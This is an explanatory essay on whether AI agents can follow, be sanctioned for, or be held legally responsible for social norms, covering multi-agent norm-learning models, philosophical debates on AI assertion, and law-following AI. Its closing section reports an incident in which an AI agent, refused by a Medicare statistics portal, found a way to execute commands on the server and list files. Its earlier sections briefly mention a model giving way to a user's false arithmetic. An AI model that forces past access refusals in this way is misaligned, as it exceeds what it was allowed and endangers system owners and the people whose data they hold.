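Their main example is the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. The men smoke the feathers as well as the shafts, use only dark feathers, and carry far more arrows than they need. On nine trips in one season, they took 402 and used nine. A machine that learned arrow-making by working out which steps improve an arrow would skip much of this and break the community's rules. The Awá mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers, and he doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

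In the model, members of a group know all the rules but not how many other members enforce them. In each encounter, two members meet an outsider who may break a rule. One member, chosen at random, is the potential victim, and the other is a bystander. The outsider obeys if the bystander is a punisher and breaks the rule otherwise. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 from obedience and loses 1 from a violation. If it is silly, the victim gains or loses nothing either way. Punishers lose a small amount in each encounter by signaling that they are punishers. Any member can leave the group for a payoff of zero, and one who leaves has no reason to return, because she learns nothing new while away.

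If a share $\theta$ of the members are punishers and signalling is free, an important encounter is worth on average

$$\theta - (1-\theta) = 2\theta - 1$$

to the victim. Staying therefore pays when more than half the members are punishers, and members must estimate $\theta$ from the bystanders they meet. Silly rules let them see whether a bystander is a punisher without risking anything. In the model, silly encounters come on top of the important ones, so if nine encounters in ten are silly, a member observes ten bystanders for every encounter in which she has something at stake.

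In an invented example, 70 per cent of a group are punishers, but a rumour has convinced one member that only 40 per cent are. She is as sure of this as if she had met ten bystanders and four had been punishers. She then has 20 more encounters, 14 of them with punishers. Her estimate rises to 18 out of 30, or 60 per cent, which gives her reason to stay. Learning this would take 20 risky encounters if every rule were important, but only about two if nine in ten encounters involved silly rules.

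Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a thousand groups of 100 agents. When signalling cost was low, groups with many silly rules kept more of their members after a false alarm made members doubt enforcement. When the share of punishers really had fallen too low, those groups broke up sooner, which spared their members the losses of staying. But at a signalling cost of 0.02 per encounter, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly and those with the fewest survived. The model also fixes in advance who is a punisher, so it explains why members benefit from seeing enforcement but not why anyone enforces.

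In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), an early version of a study published in 2022, Raphael Köster and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards by trial and error. The agents foraged for berries, some of them poisonous. The poison acted slowly, so agents had trouble connecting their poor health with what they had eaten. A taboo on the poisonous berry helped, because other agents punished violators before the illness set in. When Köster and colleagues added a taboo on a harmless berry, the agents learned to punish violations and respect the taboos faster and more reliably, because they had more practice. The game rewarded them for punishing violators, however, so the motive to enforce again came from the designers.

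### Agents that work out the norms themselves

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let norms emerge from the agents' own behaviour, whereas the designers of the foraging game decided what was taboo. Every agent could see every act of sanctioning, but otherwise each learned separately. Each had a classifier, which learned to sort behaviour into approved and disapproved, and a built-in motivation to punish as the group did.

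These two parts are enough to start a bandwagon effect. If several agents happen to punish the same act, the other agents' classifiers learn to label it as disapproved. Those agents then punish it too, which gives every classifier more evidence of disapproval. Norms did emerge in the simulations, and Vinitsky and colleagues then studied when those norms benefited the group. The agents come close to normative competence as Hadfield defines it, because they learn from sanctions which behaviour is punished. But an agent that punishes whatever the group punishes can also help entrench a harmful norm.

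Such agents need a great deal of experience. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that reason about rules explicitly and learn far faster. Each agent assumes that the others share a set of norms and follow them while pursuing their own interests. When it sees a hungry agent walk past ripe apples on someone else's land, it treats this as evidence of a rule against taking them. It updates its belief in a set of norms $N$ by Bayes' rule:

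$$P(N \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid N)\,P(N).$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a newcomer gives the apple rule a 10 per cent chance of existing. It thinks a hungry agent would leave the apples alone 90 per cent of the time if the rule existed and 30 per cent of the time if it didn't. Each time it sees a hungry agent leave the apples alone, the odds that the rule exists triple, so its confidence rises from 10 per cent to 25, 50, 75 and then 90 per cent after four sightings. It can learn the rule without seeing anyone punished, and it can combine its observations of every agent in the group.

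Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested their agents in a simulated world with apple trees, private territories and a river. Apples grow more slowly as the river becomes polluted. The possible norms included prohibitions, such as not taking apples from foreign territory, and obligations with a deadline, such as requiring agents in the cleaner's role to clean the river within 20 steps once pollution passes 30 per cent. An agent could follow every rule it considered likely enough, or pick a set of rules at random in proportion to its beliefs and try it out for a while.

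The agents needed orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learn from sanctions by trial and error. Norms persisted as experienced agents "died" and novices replaced them. Agents that began with different beliefs could also settle on shared norms, because those that tried out a rule gave the others evidence for it.

These agents would be good at following the rules of a queue but poor at enforcing them. They obey because their designers gave them an internal penalty for breaking any rule they believe in, and the model relies on that penalty instead of punishment by other agents. They also choose among rules that the designers' formal language can express, which suits explicit norms better than implicit ones.

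### "What does a person such as I do?"

Leibo and colleagues reject the assumption behind most of this work, that norms depend on agents trying to get as much reward as possible. The modeller has to choose the rewards, and small changes in them can reverse the result. In the café example, if pushing in is worth 13 instead of 10, four objectors no longer stop the man. Nobody can measure what pushing in is worth, so the modeller could defend either number.

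In Leibo and colleagues' account, people act by *predictive pattern completion*. A person in effect asks what kind of situation this is, what kind of person she is, and what a person like her does in a situation like this, and then does it. A language model continues a text in much the same way, and Leibo and colleagues model the human mind as a language model with a memory attached.

In one example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. Her memory records that she is hungry and likes apples, so the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. Remembering that eating apples is forbidden would affect her more strongly than Bob's request, and in many more situations. None of these predictions requires a number for how much Alice enjoys apples, and a remembered sanction works the same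 way.

Leibo and colleagues also use this to explain the difference between explicit and implicit norms. A person follows a newly learned explicit norm by recalling it. Long repetition makes an implicit norm part of the network that does the completing, so the person follows it without conscious attention, and argument does little to change it. The researchers compare the two to writing an instruction in a language model's prompt and retraining the model, which changes its behaviour more robustly.

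Leibo and colleagues even treat calculating one's advantage as a norm. Economists learn to list the options, estimate the consequences and choose the best, and journals reject their papers if they ignore the rules of this method. Hadza hunters make highly effective bows, but they did not know some of the trade-offs in bow design when researchers asked. They often defended their choices by saying that this was the Hadza way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would look for what such customs do for the group, as they did with the Awá's arrows. Leibo and colleagues think the bow makers are simply doing what a master bow maker does.

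The two camps also disagree about how much machines already know. The vase example comes from a well-known 2016 paper on AI safety, and Leibo and colleagues take another example from it, a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone. In 2016 this looked hard because a designer would have had to put common sense into a reward function. Leibo and colleagues argue that a designer can now tell a language model to behave as a human janitor would. This is a good answer for vases and phones, which people have written about for generations, but it is less convincing for norms that a community has adopted only recently.

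### Whether anyone needs an incentive

Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour, but claim that pattern completion can reproduce these effects, since a goal such as maximising quarterly profits can itself be part of the pattern. They also think their theory is simpler, because it has one mechanism and needs no separate list of what people want. That is debatable, since the mechanism contains everything a network has absorbed from an entire culture. They acknowledge that their theory explains less about where culture came from, because it starts with people who already have one. Hadfield and Weingast at least try to explain why self-interested agents would begin to enforce anything. A theory that can reproduce any effect of incentives is also hard to refute, so it helps to look for cases where the two accounts predict different behaviour.

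Suppose the café's regular objectors move away and the man finds out. If he queues only because he expects objections, he should start pushing in immediately. If queueing has become an implicit norm for him, he should keep queueing for a while, especially when he is distracted. Many drivers wait at a red light on an empty road at night, which looks more like habit than calculation. But an agent trained by rewards can also keep a habit that is no longer rewarded. So the drivers' behaviour is evidence that people don't constantly calculate, but only weak evidence that incentives don't explain what they do.

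Disapproval that carries no material penalty is a better test. On the equilibrium account, a mild remark from a stranger should matter only as a warning of worse to come. For Leibo and colleagues, it can change behaviour by showing what people think is appropriate. *Punish and Voice* reports an experiment in which people could contribute to a common pot or keep their money. Some groups could punish, some could send messages, and some could do both. Punishment, in the words of the paper's full title, enhances cooperation "when combined with norm-signalling". This suggests that a sanction is more than a penalty or a message alone, which is hard to explain on a purely material account of punishment. The result fits better with Hadfield and Weingast's account, in which punishers must also agree on what they are punishing.

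The accounts also differ about lone objectors. In the worked example, nobody objects unless she expects enough others to join her. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* proposes that much enforcement is far simpler: unfamiliar behaviour makes people feel bad, and people who feel bad are less friendly to whoever caused it. A customer who snaps at a queue-jumper for this reason hasn't first considered whether others will join her. Still, discomfort alone doesn't tell people how to respond. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that the rules about punishing vary substantially between societies, which suggests people learn them.

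The most useful test for machines is a norm that appears nowhere in their training. Hadfield is investigating whether a language model new to a group does better with a "normative module", which is currently mainly a prompt telling it to pay attention to what others punish. If the model can already learn new norms from a few remembered sanctions through ordinary pattern completion, the module should add little. *Reading the Room* (2026) tested language models on 48 invented norms, and other researchers have built training environments for the same skill, such as NormGym.

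A machine can probably follow norms without incentives of its own. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built a penalty for violations into their agents, and a prompt may do the same for a language model. According to *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, people most likely comply partly for the norm's own sake and partly for what they stand to gain or lose. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell think AI agents must also see that a stable order serves their own goals.

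Incentives become harder to ignore when someone else profits from a violation. Suppose the office that sends its robot for coffee tells it to get back as fast as possible. The robot may know that people in cafés queue and still skip the queue, completing the pattern of an assistant in a hurry. If glares and rebukes don't penalize the robot, the customers will have to find a way to make them matter to the office.

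## The view that sanctions cannot reach a machine

The café's customers can glare at the office's robot and tell it to go to the back of the line, and the robot may go. Sceptics can accept all of this. They deny that the customers have sanctioned the robot, because the customers' disapproval costs it nothing. Their argument has three premises:

1. Anyone who takes part in a norm-governed practice must be open to sanction by those they deal with.
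2. A response counts as a sanction only if its target has something at stake.
3. Current AI systems have nothing at stake.

It follows that current AI systems take no part in norm-governed practices. Leibo and colleagues would reject the second premise, because their definition of sensitivity to a sanction doesn't require a stake. A sceptic can answer that the definition describes how someone learns from disapproval but not why anyone would mind it.

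### Standing behind a statement

The most developed version of the argument is about assertion, which means stating that something is so. A barista makes an assertion when she tells a customer that the oat milk has run out. If she says this whenever she can't be bothered to fetch a new carton, her customers will stop believing her, and she will probably mind. Schlangen goes further in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, arguing that language as a whole rests on public standards for doing things right.

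In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for an entity to be able to assert anything. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that they are supposed to be accurate. The agents it deals with must also be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms.

A pre-trained language model has only learned to predict the next piece of text. Its outputs have no descriptive function, because the model's function is to produce likely text, which can be false. Developers usually train such a model further, and some of this fine-tuning aims at correct answers or answers grounded in evidence. Butlin and Viebahn conclude that the outputs of models fine-tuned in this way may have a descriptive function, but that these models still can't make assertions because nobody can sanction them.

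According to Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, Butlin and Viebahn think a user cannot sanction a chatbot by ceasing to trust it. Butlin and Viebahn place three conditions on being open to sanction. First, people must keep track of how credible the speaker is, which they can do with chatbots. Second, the speaker must be sensitive to this. Some chatbots may be, because developers adjust them in response to people's ratings of their answers. Third, losing credibility must be bad for the speaker, and Butlin and Viebahn think even advanced chatbots fail this condition.

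Butlin and Viebahn defend this view with an imaginary thermometer. It has a button for people to press when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses it cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its accuracy and it responds to them, but it would be odd to say that they had sanctioned it or that its readings were assertions. They think the thermometer has no interests of its own for a bad reputation to harm.

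They don't fully explain what having interests involves, but they suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about some property of itself or its surroundings. They see little reason to think that any current chatbot meets either condition. The journal accepted their paper in April 2024, so this judgment covers only the chatbots of that time.

If caring doesn't require consciousness, machines might be able to care. Suppose a software agent runs an online bicycle shop, and its goal is to keep the shop in business for years. If it lies about the condition of a bicycle and buyers find out, they will go elsewhere, which sets back the agent's goal. Without an account of caring, it is hard to say what the agent lacks, though a sceptic might say that it only behaves as if it cared about the shop. So of the three premises, engineers are most likely to overturn the claim that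 machines have nothing at stake.

### Toddlers and thermometers

Williams and Bayne think this argument and several others against chatbot assertion have weight, but don't justify concluding outright that chatbots can't assert anything. Chatbots do much of what asserters do. They can often explain a claim, defend it against a challenge and withdraw it when someone shows it is wrong. They also switch between stating facts, asking questions and telling stories, and users worry about a falsehood in an answer but not in a story they asked for.

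Williams and Bayne compare chatbots to small children. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when her aunt asks about her day is doing something close to asserting that she went to the zoo. She may only partly understand the word, and she doesn't guard her reputation for honesty as an adult would. But she can learn when someone corrects her, for example by telling her that the animal in her book is a rhinoceros and not a dinosaur. Williams and Bayne call her a "proto-asserter", someone who has only some of the abilities that assertion involves, or has them only in part. They think chatbots are proto-asserters too, with a different mix of abilities.

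On this view, the thermometer isn't even a proto-asserter, because it can't defend a reading, explain it or do anything else with words. Williams and Bayne expect that if it gained these abilities one by one, people would become less sure that it asserts nothing.

This reply is an objection to the all-or-nothing form of the argument. If taking part comes in degrees, a chatbot that is only partly open to sanction may still take part to some extent. But Williams and Bayne quote the philosophers Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, who doubt that anything can be partly a speech act, since promising and betting don't seem to come in degrees.

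Williams and Bayne say that losing credibility isn't bad for young children in any robust sense, which suggests that a speaker can begin to take part in norm-governed social life without a reputation to protect. But a toddler still wants attention and can be hurt by a harsh word. Her case therefore doesn't show that something with no interests at all could take part, which is what the sceptic denies.

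### Speaking for somebody else

Butlin and Viebahn also consider proxy assertions, which AI systems can generate on behalf of people. These assertions seem to offer an easy solution. When a shop's chatbot tells a customer that the shop closes at six, the shop has made the claim, and the customer can complain to the shop.

According to Williams and Bayne, Butlin and Viebahn distinguish two kinds of spokesperson. A spokeswoman who reads out a prepared statement merely conveys someone else's assertion. A spokeswoman who answers questions freely makes her own assertions about what her employer believes, and people can sanction her if she gets this wrong. If a chatbot is like the first spokeswoman, it asserts nothing itself, but if it is like the second, it must be open to sanction, which again raises the problem of whether a machine can be sanctioned.

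The solution also needs a person or organisation for the chatbot to speak for. Williams and Bayne think a police department could play this role if it used an AI system to issue traffic fines and endorsed whatever the system wrote. But when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot about the capital of Chad, it is hard to say whose assertion the answer would be. The company that runs the chatbot hasn't considered the question and may never see the reply.

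*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* raises a different objection, that people can't make sense of their dealings with chatbots unless they hold the chatbots responsible for what they say. It concludes that we must either broaden our idea of responsibility or decide that chatbots don't really speak, which would leave us without words for what they do. The sceptic can accept that people talk to chatbots as though they were responsible, but deny that this shows they are, just as shouting at a printer doesn't show that the printer can be at fault.

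### Giving one's word

A barista who tells a customer that the oat milk has run out gives the customer her word. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that present-day language models can't make assertions like this because they can't cooperate. Almotahari uses "assertion" narrowly, for speech meant to pass on knowledge as part of a shared inquiry. The idea of cooperation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who described conversation as a joint activity in which each speaker contributes what its purpose requires.

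On this account, a cooperative speaker has *discursive respect* for her partner. She is disposed to give proper weight to what the partner wants from the conversation when she decides what to say, and to act accordingly. Respect limits her choices in a way that admiration need not, since one can admire a stamp collector's knowledge without acting any differently.

On this view, language models can't speak cooperatively, because cooperative speech requires discursive respect and they are incapable of it. To assert something, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that successful human assertions do, which takes the ability to cooperate. The conclusion is that language models can't assert anything.

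The claim that models are incapable of discursive respect needs the most defence, since a helpful chatbot may seem to have plenty of it. Almotahari tests the claim by asking what we would owe a model that had it. In a joint project that depends on cooperation, someone who benefits from a partner's respect and gives none back is "mooching", which is unfair. So if a chatbot had discursive respect for its users, they would owe it the same respect. But users don't owe a chatbot this respect. They can close the browser tab while it is answering without owing it the explanation or apology they would owe a friend if they walked away in the middle of her sentence.

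Almotahari suggests that vulnerability explains the difference. Discursive disrespect can make a person "feel small" or threaten her picture of herself, and present-day language models can't suffer this kind of harm. So the argument starts from cooperation but ends up relying on the premise that machines have nothing at stake.

One weakness in the argument is that the definition of discursive respect describes a disposition and doesn't mention vulnerability. By Almotahari's reasoning, a machine that always gave proper weight to its users' aims, but that nothing could harm, couldn't really have this disposition if we owed it nothing. It seems more natural to say that the machine has the disposition and that nobody can treat it unfairly.

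Almotahari allows that adults can show discursive respect to very young children without being owed it in return, because the adult acts as a caretaker. Almotahari says such exchanges aren't cooperative in Grice's sense, and one sign is that we don't expect the child to hint at things in the normal way. Yet people do expect this of chatbots. If a user says she needs aspirin tonight and the chatbot mentions a pharmacy round the corner, she will assume the pharmacy is open. By this measure, her conversation with the chatbot looks more like one between adults.

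Some people also feel that they should be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares them to video-game players who dislike hurting a virtual dog, although they know it isn't real. In both cases, a pretence affects feelings outside the pretence. Those who think that a community decides who takes part could instead see this politeness as the beginning of a norm.

Even if these objections succeed, Almotahari has identified something people lose when they rely on a machine. A language model can still pass on knowledge, perhaps as a reliable clock does, but people it misleads can't accuse it of breaking its word, any more than they could accuse a slow clock that made them miss a train.

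### Punishment, guilt and companies

The same doubt arises about more serious wrongs, such as a war crime committed by an autonomous weapon. In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that we could hold the weapon itself responsible only if we could punish it, and that we can't punish something that can't suffer. In 2017, Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned that a purely artificial legal person might violate people's rights and be very hard to hold to account.

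Another argument concerns guilt. In 2021, the philosopher Carissa Véliz imagined "moral zombies", creatures that affect others for good or ill but feel nothing, neither joy at saving a life nor guilt at taking one. Véliz argues that something without feelings can't value anything and therefore can't act for moral reasons. A moral zombie may have a ranked list of "values", but to the zombie they are only items on a list. She thinks algorithms are in the same position.

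The philosopher Stephen Darwall's work on accountability suggests a further difficulty. Suppose a man is standing on a woman's foot and she tells him to get off. He already had a reason to move, because he was hurting her. Her demand gives him another reason, which depends on her authority to make demands of him and on his being answerable to her. A robot could step off as soon as its sensors detected her foot or she spoke. A sceptic will say that the robot has obeyed a command without recognising that she had any right to complain.

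Companies are a counterexample to the claim that punishment requires suffering. A company has no feelings of its own, but courts fine it, customers boycott it and newspapers condemn it. It can also respond by explaining what went wrong, compensating the victims and changing its procedures. In 2021, the philosopher Christian List compared companies with AI systems, pointing out that both are non-human agents with goals. He tentatively argued that AI systems, like companies, might count as morally responsible under certain conditions.

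A defender of Sparrow could reply that a company consists of people. The directors lose their bonuses and the employees feel ashamed, so the punishment reaches someone who can suffer. This is often true, but a fine can also lead a company to change its policy after everyone to blame has left, and its new managers may feel no guilt about what their predecessors did.

The comparison therefore gives good reason to doubt that a target must be able to suffer. It is weaker evidence against the claim that a target must have something at stake. A fine takes money that a company needs for its plans, and a bad enough scandal can put it out of business. A chatbot that owns nothing and has no plans beyond the present conversation does not have comparable stakes, although the agent running the bicycle shop might.

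Véliz can also reply that companies act for moral reasons only because the people in them do. On that view, a machine with no people inside it would still be a moral zombie. But a café's norms don't usually require people to follow them for moral reasons. A man who waits his turn only because he dislikes being shouted at is still taking part in the queue, and the other customers can hold him to its rules.

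### Keeping to a norm as it gets harder

If feelings aren't the test, something else must distinguish an agent that answers to a norm from one that only appears to. Outward signs of remorse are not enough. Dogs that have taken food from the table often look guilty, but studies have found that they look the same when they have done nothing wrong but expect a scolding. Image generators asked for "a room with no elephant" have produced a picture with an elephant in it, apologised, and then produced another.

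Both examples appear in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, by Fleig-Goldstein (2026), which proposes that an agent can be accountable if it has a strong enough commitment to the relevant norm. This test doesn't depend on finding feelings or beliefs inside a machine. Someone with a commitment can fail to live up to it, but must be ready to accept criticism and try to do better.

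Fleig-Goldstein argues that an agent has a commitment exactly when it has a *meta-reflective capacity* towards a goal. This is the ability to keep doing as well as its limits allow when those limits change. For example, a rule of thumb that works well for a chess program searching five moves ahead may work poorly when it searches fifty moves ahead. A program with this capacity would change its approach accordingly. To test for the capacity, a researcher chooses a goal, adds or removes a constraint, and sees whether the system adapts. The constraint can be anything about the system that makes the goal harder, such as a small memory, hunger or misleading information.

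The test also measures how strong a commitment is. Let $F_A$ be the set of constraints under which agent $A$ stops doing as well as it could, and $F_B$ the same set for agent $B$. Then $A$ has the stronger commitment if

$$F_A \subsetneq F_B,$$

meaning that everything that defeats $A$ also defeats $B$, and something else defeats $B$ as well. Imagine three robots that normally queue. The first pushes in only when its owner tells it to hurry. The second pushes in when its owner tells it to hurry and also when its battery is low, so it is less committed to queueing than the first. The third pushes in only when a stranger lies to it about where the line starts. The definition doesn't rank the third robot against either of the others, because neither set contains the other.

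Fleig-Goldstein's account also distinguishes a weak commitment from a norm with an exception. Two vegans might both eat meat if they were starving on a desert island. One thinks it is wrong but gives in, while the other thinks veganism doesn't apply to people who are starving. They behave the same way unless their limits change. More self-control, for example, might stop the first from eating meat but wouldn't affect the second.

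The prompt is the easiest constraint to change for a language model. Fleig-Goldstein cites an exchange in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, correctly added three and three but gave way when the user insisted that the answer was seven. Its successor, GPT-4, kept to the right answer. Fleig-Goldstein takes this as a sign that GPT-4 had a genuine but limited commitment to norms of reasoning, but one sum is weak evidence for that. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to give way on easy arithmetic, in which case it had a better habit but no general ability to adapt. A convincing test would put the same norm under many kinds of pressure, including some that the developers hadn't thought of.

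Not every failure shows that an agent lacks a commitment. A driver who misses a speed-limit sign because another car is overtaking dangerously has an excuse. If she misses it because she is upset about work, she deserves a ticket but can keep her licence. If she repeatedly drives drunk, she should lose her licence, because she has shown she isn't competent to drive. Fleig-Goldstein thinks these judgments depend mainly on whether the agent could reasonably have overcome the limitation. Machines will need a new set of judgments, because they fail in ways people don't. For example, changing a few pixels can make an image classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign.

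This account mainly challenges the premise that a sanction works only if the agent has something at stake. If the purpose of criticism is to get an agent to do better, it succeeds when the agent does better, whether or not the agent minds. The sceptic will ask how this differs from pressing the button on the thermometer. Fleig-Goldstein can answer that the thermometer has one fixed response, while a committed agent finds new ways to follow the norm when the old ones stop working.

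That difference is real, but it may not be the one that matters to the sceptic. The researcher who runs the test chooses the goal, and Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a system could be committed to winning at chess. A chess program that finds a way to win despite every handicap isn't answering to anyone. Monti's *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* draws on Jürgen Habermas, for whom people settle norms by giving and questioning reasons. Monti argues that chatbots adapt to what users tell them but don't change their conduct by reflecting on the norms they follow. An agent could pass Fleig-Goldstein's test for queueing and still be unable to take part in an argument about whether the queue was fair.

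The test is still useful to someone who accepts this criticism. Butlin and Viebahn leave open what it would take for a machine to care about something, and persistence under changing pressure is a plausible part of the answer. If the bicycle-shop agent kept looking for ways to preserve buyers' trust as this became harder, it would be more difficult to claim that the agent had nothing at stake.

### Whether the law needs a real agent

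The question becomes more practical when it concerns legal responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people use "responsibility" in several senses that overlap with liability, accountability and blame, so a machine might be responsible in one sense but not in another.

Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, considers the claim that the law cannot hold an AI system responsible because the system isn't a real agent. Proponents say AI systems lack qualities such as consciousness, free will or the ability to act intentionally. Waltermann answers that law is a social construct, so legislators can assign responsibility to an entity whether or not it has these qualities.

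One might accept this and still think that legislators shouldn't do so. Waltermann replies by denying that "real" agency exists, even in human beings. People feel that their desires and intentions cause what they do, and they see one another the same way. Waltermann draws on philosophy and the cognitive sciences to argue that this impression doesn't identify a special class of real agents for the law to copy. This claim is much more controversial than the point about social constructs, and a reader who rejects it can still accept that the law has a choice.

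Waltermann gives a practical reason for making use of that choice. Suppose a software agent breaks a contract in a way that its operator neither intended nor could have foreseen. Under German law as Waltermann describes it, the software can't be liable because it lacks the legal capacity to act. If the operator can show that it broke no duty of its own, it isn't liable either, and the other party bears the loss. Waltermann thinks the law could close such gaps in several ways, including holding the AI system responsible together with a person or company.

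This undermines any attempt to derive a rule about legal liability from the qualities machines lack. But it doesn't refute the sceptic's point about sanctions, because a court can declare a machine liable without making the machine any more sensitive to the judgment.

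## The view that people and organisations must answer for the machine

Some people, such as the Oklahoma legislator who wants AI to have no more rights than a hammer, would not hold the machine responsible. They start from the point that a fine matters to the office that owns a robot, even though it may mean nothing to the robot. On their view, we should apply our standards to a person or organisation together with its AI. When the robot pushes into the café queue, the office has pushed in, so the office should apologise and make sure the robot waits next time.

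An office and its robot form a single unit, like Haugeland's beehive, if punishing the people in the office changes what the robot does. Nobody then has to settle whether machines can suffer or care about anything, because the people in the unit can. But this depends on the connection between the people and the robot, which can fail.

### From a complaint to a changed machine

Suppose the barista reads the company's name on the robot's side and rings the office. The manager is embarrassed. She discovers that someone told the robot to get back as fast as possible, so she adds an instruction to wait its turn, and the next day it does.

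For this to work, someone must notice the violation and trace the robot to its owner. The owner must also care about the complaint and be able to change what the robot does. An office can reword the robot's instructions or stop using it, but only the developer can retrain the language model inside. The office may therefore have to complain to the robot's supplier, which may have to complain to the developer.

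Small sanctions against a robot rarely reach the office responsible for it. A customer can easily glare at the robot, but to complain to the office she has to find an address and write an email. Suppose that pushing into a queue saves the office £2 in staff time per trip, and that each complaint costs it £30 in apologies and embarrassment. If one trip in 20 leads to a complaint, pushing in costs the office an average of £1.50 a trip, which is less than it saves. If one trip in ten does, the cost rises to £3 and the office has a reason to change the robot. A human assistant who pushed in would bring the office the same complaints, but she would also face glares on every trip.

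### Where the chain breaks

If an agent keeps running after its owner is gone, there is no one to complain to, so Leibo and colleagues want courts to be able to arrest the agent as they can arrest a ship. In other cases, responsibility is spread across too many people. One company trains a model to be helpful, another builds it into a robot, a third leases the robot to an office, and the office tells it to hurry. None of them decided that it should jump queues. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands when writing about government officials, and later writers applied the idea to computing. Even if the companies share the liability, each may wait for another to fix the robot.

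The machine may also do something that nobody foresaw. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We usually blame people only for what they could control, and the maker of a learning machine can't fully predict or control what it will do. Legislators could make owners pay for any harm their AI does, however careful they were, as many legal systems already do with keepers of wild animals. This would give owners a reason to take precautions, but it wouldn't settle whom to blame. The gap shrinks with experience, because a developer can hardly claim that a second incident of the same kind was unforeseeable.

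People sometimes blame the wrong person when an automated system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system may similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The plane's speed readings became unreliable, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand in those conditions, lost control. People can easily blame the pilots and overlook the automation that had left them out of practice.

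A crumple zone is unfair to the operator and defeats the purpose of holding people responsible for machines. If customers shout at the intern who holds the café door open for the robot, the intern may feel terrible, but the shouting won't stop the robot from pushing in again.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

Holding the owner responsible works best when the owner wants to obey the law. An owner who wants to break it will prefer an agent that does whatever it is told. Human employees sometimes refuse illegal orders. The legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors propose *law-following AI*, in which developers would likewise design AI agents to refuse to act illegally for the people they serve.

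The proposal has a legal problem, which O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, calls the Law-Grounding Problem. The law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons, so no law applies to them. Taken literally, an instruction to do nothing illegal would therefore not rule out anything an agent might do.

One way round this is O'Keefe's Fictive Approach, under which an AI agent counts as breaking the law if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. This requires no new legal category, and it probably matches what people mean when they say that a chatbot infringed copyright. Lawyers can already discuss whether the King of England acted lawfully in a similar way, by asking what would follow if he had no immunity from prosecution.

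In their survey *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), Kolt, Caputo, O'Keefe and colleagues find some support for this approach in recent laws in California and New York. Both laws refer to AI conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

O'Keefe prefers the Actual Approach in at least some cases. Under this approach, the law would impose real duties on AI agents, making them "legal actors", but it wouldn't have to give them any rights. O'Keefe understands legal personhood as a bundle of duties and rights, so an agent with duties alone would not be a legal person. Legislators could add rights later if they saw good reason to.

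The main argument for real duties is that agents may soon do things no human could. They might copy themselves and delegate work to the copies, deal with hundreds of people at once, or erase their own memories. If an agent routinely deleted its record of each negotiation, including one that later led to a lawsuit, a judge using the Fictive Approach would have to decide whether this was more like shredding documents or forgetting a conversation. The approach also can't handle laws written only for machines. No human could break a law requiring AI agents to say that they are AI, so there would be no human case to compare.

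O'Keefe's other argument draws on *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), the doctrine that makes an employer liable for wrongs its employees commit at work. Some scholars want to make the users of AI agents liable in the same way. But the doctrine applies only if the employee has committed a legal wrong, and an agent with no legal duties can't commit one. Giving the agent legal duties would therefore make it easier to hold its users liable.

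These arguments show that real duties would be convenient, but not that they are necessary. A legislature could require companies to make their agents identify themselves, which would put the duty on someone who can pay a fine. O'Keefe also accepts that courts could use the Fictive Approach for employers' liability. Tennessee has excluded machines from its legal definition of a person, so a law there that forbids "a person" to do something wouldn't apply to an agent unless legislators said so separately.

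Neither approach gives the machine a reason to care about its duties. Developers would have to build in the refusals, and Kolt and colleagues don't see legal alignment as a substitute for regulating developers. Developers would also need to decide which country's law an agent should follow. Kolt and colleagues list several possibilities, including where the agent operates, where its developer is based or where the people it affects live. They add that concepts such as criminal intent may not suit machines.

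### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was using an internal AI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government emails and text messages, reports that early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

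The portal blocked some of the agent's requests. The agent then found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It listed files, read parts of internal programs, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

The portal's refusals were a little like the barista's refusal to serve the man who pushed in. A person might have concluded from them that she wasn't supposed to have the data, but the agent looked for another way in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. An agent designed to follow the law might have stopped after the refusals.

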